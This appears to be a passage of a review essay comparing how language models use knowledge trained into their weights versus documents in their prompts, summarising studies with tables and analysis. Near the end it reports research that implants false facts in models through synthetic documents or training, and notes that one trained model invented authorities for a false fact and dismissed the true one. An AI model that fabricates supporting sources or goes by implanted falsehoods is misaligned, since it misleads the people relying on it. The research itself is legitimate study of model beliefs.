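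How developers organise the work also matters. When the LongCat team replaced a simple loop of searching and writing with its full workflow of several planners, separate researchers for each section, and editors, the same model's score on DeepResearch Bench II rose from 33.1 to 48.7. A model's apparent inability to reason about sources may therefore be partly due to how the product divides the task.

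### Separating memory from search

An agent's report mixes retrieved and trained-in knowledge, even when every sentence has a citation. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested several models without their search tools on four benchmarks meant to test searching. The models still answered 20.4% to 62.0% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. An agent may therefore search mainly to confirm an answer it already has.

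*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) compared the same models with and without search on 250 questions about fusion research. Two search systems raised Gemma 4's score from 34.7 to about 49, but GPT-5.4's only from 63.2 to about 64, probably because its training had already given it most of the information they found.

*AgentIdeaBench* (2026) gave 28 open models a more creative task, proposing research hypotheses. Their average score was 4.82 from memory, 4.72 with a supplied set of references and 5.05 when they could search for themselves. The small drop with supplied references could be due to chance, so having the papers in the prompt did not clearly help or harm the ideas.

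Han and colleagues' results are more favourable to trained-in knowledge. Leaving aside the scores for external information, models that reasoned without searching wrote better reports than full research systems or models with search. However, Han and colleagues based their 50 tasks on difficult academic exam questions, for which a strong model may need reasoning more than new facts.

In all these comparisons, search changes what information a model has as well as where that information comes from. It also adds irrelevant text and often new instructions. To isolate the effect of the source, an experimenter could choose subjects on which a model can state every necessary fact from memory. The model would write one analysis from memory and another from short pages containing the same facts but none of the conclusions. The experimenter would ask for inferences both times without requiring citations,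 and graders would not know which analysis was which. Nobody seems to have made this comparison with a research agent.

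## Experiments that move documents into the weights

Several teams have trained models on documents that the models could have read in their prompts, then tested what they could do without the text. These experiments are the closest anyone has come to directly testing whether models reason better from their weights than from their prompts. Lampinen and colleagues used short invented documents, but most of the experiments below use real documents and much more training text.

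### Rewriting a small library

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, started with 265 articles and short books totaling about 1.3 million tokens. They took 4,609 multiple-choice questions about these texts and added the relevant title and author to each, so that a model could answer it closed-book.

Training Llama 3 8B on the texts themselves made it worse at answering the questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the narrow material harmed the model's general abilities, and that each fact appeared in too few forms for the model to learn it.

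Yang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write a much larger set of texts, using a method they call EntiGraph. GPT-4 first lists the people, places and concepts in an article. It then takes them in pairs and groups of three and writes a passage about how they are related in that article. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the original amount. They also tried rewording the articles, but this helped much less.

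The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, which could reason in writing. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Closed-book | With retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| After training on the EntiGraph text | 56.2% | 62.6% |

Training gave the model 80% of the improvement that retrieval did. The search found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, so better search could have added little. Combining training and retrieval worked best, but only by about two points over retrieval alone. Closed-book accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the synthetic text doubled, so matching retrieval this way would take much more text.

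The synthetic text helps even though it adds no new facts about the articles. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model. An article may link A to B in one place and B to C in another. Training on the article teaches the language model both links, but not the link from A to C. GPT-4, with the whole article in its prompt, can write a passage that links A to C directly.

In the mathematical version, each entity has λ links on average, to entities chosen at random. The language model memorises the links in its training text and infers nothing from them. At each step, the algorithm picks two entities and looks for a path from one to the other. If it finds a path, it adds a direct link from the first entity to every later one on it. With many entities, the share of pairs the language model knows approaches

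(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = exp(λ(ρ − 1))

With two links per entity, ρ is about 0.20 and the limit is about 63%. The remaining pairs have no path between them, so rewriting cannot connect them. A more general form of this model closely fitted the growth in Llama's accuracy.

On this account, GPT-4 does all the inference while it has the article in its prompt, and Llama only memorises the results. The experiment is therefore good evidence that it is useful to have conclusions in the weights, but not that a model draws conclusions better from what is in its weights. In one example that goes beyond memorising, Yang and colleagues' trained model compared the journalist David Plotz's article on American dentistry with his article on the film *Fight Club*, although no synthetic passage covered both.

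### Letting a model choose how to study

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), a team mostly at Meta let the model choose how to rewrite each document. The model proposes ways to study the document, such as putting events on a timeline, drawing analogies or writing quiz questions, then applies each one separately to produce its own training text. In one version, it starts by generating the kind of questions it will have to answer.

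Lin and colleagues generated about four billion words with each method they compared, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. They used two question sets, SimpleWikiQA and FinanceBench. SimpleWikiQA has 3,449 questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia. FinanceBench covers companies' financial filings, and its questions range from finding a figure to numerical and logical reasoning.

| Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench: finding information | FinanceBench: all questions |
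|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Trained on the original documents | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Trained on rewordings | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Trained on questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading with imagined questions | 66.3% | 61.5% | 25.2% |
| Untrained, with gold context | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

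On SimpleWikiQA, the 8B model did as well after training with Active Reading as it did with gold context in its prompt. But a 70B Llama model scored 90.6% with gold context, so the 8B model made poor use of the documents in its prompt. The result is better evidence of how well Active Reading teaches facts than of how well a prompt can supply them.

On FinanceBench, the model did much better with gold context than with training on the documents. Lin and colleagues conclude that models still reason better with documents in the prompt. The scores fit this conclusion, since the trained model reached 78% of the gold-context score on questions that mostly required finding information, but only 60% on the full set. However, weaker recall alone could explain the difference. If a typical question in the full set needed two figures, and the model's chances of recalling each were independent, it would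 reach 61% of the gold-context score (0.78²) even if it reasoned as well with recalled figures as with figures in the prompt.

A model can do well on SimpleWikiQA without inferring anything. Lin and colleagues checked the generated text for 100 of the questions and found that every method soon produced passages containing most of the answers. Generated questions and answers covered the most test answers but taught the model less than Active Reading. Lin and colleagues think Active Reading works better because its text is more varied.

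Recall also worsened as the collection grew. The documents for SimpleWikiQA make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia, and accuracy fell substantially when Lin and colleagues added other articles to the training set. They reversed the loss by raising the learning rate and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. They then applied Active Reading to all of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens. The resulting model scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, the larger set from which SimpleWikiQA comes, compared with 7.3% for the original Llama.

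### Turning each document into an adapter

Training on billions of words is impractical for a document that someone uploaded a minute ago. A cheaper option is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that software can add to a model and remove again. The usual kind, called LoRA, changes a weight matrix *W* to

*W*′ = *W* + *AB*ᵀ

where *A* and *B* have so few columns that they take up little space.

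Su and colleagues claimed that models may never use documents in a prompt as effectively as their own knowledge. Their method, parametric RAG, uses a separate adapter for each document. They have the model rewrite the document once and write three questions and answers about it, then train the adapter on the result. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves three documents and adds their adapters to the model, leaving the text out of the prompt.

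The table shows scores for Llama 3 8B on four sets of questions. The scores, out of 100, give partial credit for partly correct answers. All the sets except PopQA involve combining facts.

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | PopQA | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 33.7 | 22.8 | 16.1 | 35.5 |
| Parametric RAG | 39.3 | 35.6 | 24.1 | 45.4 |
| Both together | 42.6 | 45.6 | 30.6 | 47.3 |
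| Ordinary RAG, model first trained on 600 sample questions | 40.6 | 40.1 | 38.7 | 50.7 |
| Parametric RAG, adapters first trained on the same questions | 42.0 | 45.0 | 29.5 | 55.9 |

Although the first two rows seem to support Su and colleagues' claim, ordinary RAG with 600 sample questions overtook the basic version of parametric RAG on all four sets. The sample questions came from the same benchmarks and not from the retrieved documents, so they probably taught the model more about how to answer such questions than about the facts it needed. Parametric RAG always includes some practice in answering questions, because each adapter trains on questions and answers.

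When both methods had the sample questions, parametric RAG scored 1.5 to 5.2 points higher on the three sets that involve combining facts, and 9.2 points lower on PopQA. This is some evidence that adapters help with inference, but the effect is much smaller than the first two rows suggest. In addition, the documents came from Wikipedia, so an adapter may only have helped Llama recall facts from its pretraining.

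Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, removed the need to train a separate adapter for each document. Their team, mostly at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, trained a second network that reads a document and produces an adapter in less than a second. The goal of this training is to minimise

KL( *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) ‖ *p*꜀(*y* | *x*) )

where *c* is a document, *x* a question and *y* an answer. The first probability comes from the model with the document in its prompt, and the second from the model with the adapter instead. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much they differ. The training therefore rewards the adapter for reproducing the answers that the model would give from its prompt, including the wrong ones. An adapter can make those answers much cheaper, but this training gives no reason to expect deeper reasoning than the prompt allows.

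The main tests mostly measured recall. In the first, Gemma 2 2B had to report a four-digit number from somewhere in a long document. The method was almost perfect on documents of up to 40,000 tokens, five times what Gemma can read in its prompt. For a document of 128,000 tokens, the adapter needed less than 50 megabytes of extra memory, while putting the document in the prompt needed over 12 gigabytes.

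On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in the passage, the adapter reached 82.5% of the score the model achieved with the passage in its prompt. Charakorn and colleagues also tested the method on DROP, which requires operations such as counting or arithmetic on facts in a passage, and ROPES, which requires applying background knowledge to a new situation. On all three, the method scored higher than ordinary distillation given limited time and computing power, but lower than the model with the passage in its prompt.

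*Internalizer* (2026) extends the idea to a DeepSeek model with 284 billion weights. With its adapters, the model correctly predicts 84.9% of the tokens in unseen documents, about 22 percentage points more than without them. This tests only how well the model reproduces text. The paper's conclusion proposes measuring next whether the adapters help with real tasks.

### Acting on an implanted fact

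A model that has absorbed a fact should use it even when nobody mentions it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false facts, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They compared three ways of implanting a fact in Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a system prompt, the best of 20 that Claude wrote to be as convincing as possible. The second was AlphaEdit, a method that changes selected weights directly. The third was training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true.

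Slocum and colleagues tested generality in three ways. They asked the model to do a task that depends on the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven. They asked about its consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries. They also asked for rough estimates several steps removed from the fact, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens.

Prompting and synthetic documents both worked well on these tests, except with obviously false facts, while direct editing worked poorly. The prompting result is strong evidence against the view that models only restate what is in their prompts. The oven task resembles the Skarrow packing list but was easier in one respect, because its system prompt covered only one fact and was designed to make the model accept it.

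Prompting did much worse than training on synthetic documents in robustness tests. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text containing the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, while trained models mostly kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, also hardly weakened the trained-in beliefs.

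These tests measure how firmly a model holds a fact, not how well it reasons with it. A model given a false baking temperature in its prompt still has the correct one in its weights, so it is reasonable for it to give up the false one under pressure. A document about something the model knows nothing about, such as the Skarrow ferry, would not conflict with knowledge in the weights in the same way. The two methods also used very different amounts of text, one prompt versus 40,000 documents.

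In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a model treat facts in its prompt like facts learned in training. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents covering up to 10,000 false facts. Each document followed a prompt that stated its fact in a marked section. They then put new facts in that section and measured how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt as its source.

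On simple questions, this rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training with 100 facts and 86% after training with 10,000. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the trained model used most kinds of new fact nearly as often as models trained separately on each one. It did worse on events that happened after its original training data ended, and backed down more easily when a user objected. How a model treats its prompt therefore depends partly on its training.

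In the tests of use and robustness, when the original model followed a fact, it almost always said where the fact came from, which counted as a failure. Its low score therefore doesn't mean that it ignored the facts, and someone reading a research report would usually prefer to be told the source. The trained model sometimes invented authorities to support a false fact and dismissed the true one as outdated.

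### Keeping up with changing facts

In *Believe It or Not*, each model usually had to learn one new fact, but a model in use has to absorb many changes while keeping what it already knows. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) tested this with real events from January 2024 to October 2025, all after the tested models' training data ended.

Some of the questions require one new fact, such as who the world's richest person was on a given date. Others require several facts about the same subject, such as everyone who held that position in 2024. The hardest combine facts about different subjects. One of these is which company's rising share price pushed Elon Musk out of the top position on 10 September 2025. The answer is Oracle, because Larry Ellison replaced him. Other questions cover events before 2024, to test whether the model keeps its older knowledge.

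| Llama 3.1 8B | Before 2024 | One new fact | Several facts, one subject | Several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.9% | 11.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | 35.1% | 71.2% | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| Ordinary RAG | 10.8% | 80.3% | 39.9% | 16.9% |
| RAG with repeated searches | 6.3% | 64.5% | 47.2% | 32.2% |
| Chronos | 50.5% | 92.4% | 63.8% | 61.0% |

After fine-tuning, the model could recall most of the single facts but could rarely combine them. This agrees with Balesni and colleagues' results for immediate answers. Three methods that edit the weights directly did no better than the original model on single new facts, and one of them reduced the model's accuracy on older events to 10.8%.

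The comparison between fine-tuning and ordinary RAG is clearest for questions about one subject. The scores in the last column are consistent with a set of only 59 questions, of which fine-tuning got 6 right and ordinary RAG 10, so that difference could be due to chance. Questions about one subject often ask for a complete list, and a model that omits one name gets no credit, so some of the fine-tuned model's errors may be failures of recall.

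RAG had a different weakness, which was questions about events before 2024. The collection contained only facts from 2024 onwards, so searches returned documents that didn't contain the answer. With these documents, the model usually failed to give an answer it already had in its weights. GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions fell from 61.3% without documents to 9.9% with them.

Chronos, Liu and colleagues' own system, avoids this without changing the weights. The model writes down relevant events it remembers, puts them on a timeline with the retrieved facts, and searches again for anything missing. Without the recall step, GPT-4o's accuracy on older events fell from 64.0% to 6.3%. Without the search for missing facts, its accuracy on questions about several subjects fell from 71.2% to 52.5%. Much of the difficulty of combining facts was therefore in getting the right ones, including those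 the model already knew, into the prompt in a usable order.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off. None of them retrieves documents for each question. Two methods change only a standing prompt, four change all the weights, and two compress the new material into adapters or temporary changes to the weights.

In one test, the model had to learn facts that changed on Wikipedia from month to month without losing facts that stayed the same. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt, scored highest on the changed facts, but it reached at most 0.24 out of 1, and its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Training the model to learn new facts while staying close to its earlier answers lowered the score on unchanged facts more, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning slightly improved the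 score on changed facts without this loss. With the compression methods, the model kept the old facts but learned almost nothing new.

Another test required the kind of implicit knowledge that Lee thinks models can't build from what they read. The model studied companies' annual reports year by year and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. No report states a rule for this, so the model had to learn weak patterns across many of them. The training method that stays close to earlier answers reached about 62% accuracy on later years, compared with about 50% before training. Both prompt-based methods got worse at predicting later years, and GEPA's prompt filled with generic advice on financial analysis.

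This gives Lee some support, but training didn't reliably find the patterns either. Predictions stayed near chance after ordinary fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning made them worse. The reports are from 2015 to 2020, so Qwen3 may also have learned from its pretraining data how some of the companies fared.

*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which tests whether a system can combine new facts with what it already knows, and whether it brings up a new fact when a question is only indirectly related to it. The new facts come from news events, changes to programming tools and users' personal histories. Both retrieval and training methods failed systematically, so moving new information into the weights has not solved the problem of bringing up indirectly relevant facts.

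### Forgetting and lost sources

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that models which learned more new facts also forgot more old ones. This was true across different models, learning rates and adapter sizes, although some models still gained more than they lost.

Training a model on a new fact can also change how it treats unrelated things. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the "Ondari River". The models' scores on three standard tests of general ability barely changed, so those tests would not have revealed the damage. Slocum and colleagues had to mix ordinary web text into the training data and put a marker before each synthetic document to stop the model from bringing up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions.

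A fact in the weights also loses its source. In *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026), Gao, Huang and colleagues argue that nobody can read or cite such a fact, or move it to another model, and that correcting it may have side effects. They prefer to keep knowledge in explicit records that include its source and when it applies. Separate adapters for each document partly solve these problems. If the Skarrow ferry changed its timetable, an operator could delete the old document's adapter and make a new one. The system could also list the documents whose adapters it used for an answer, but it couldn't show a reader which sentence supported the answer unless it put the text back in the prompt.
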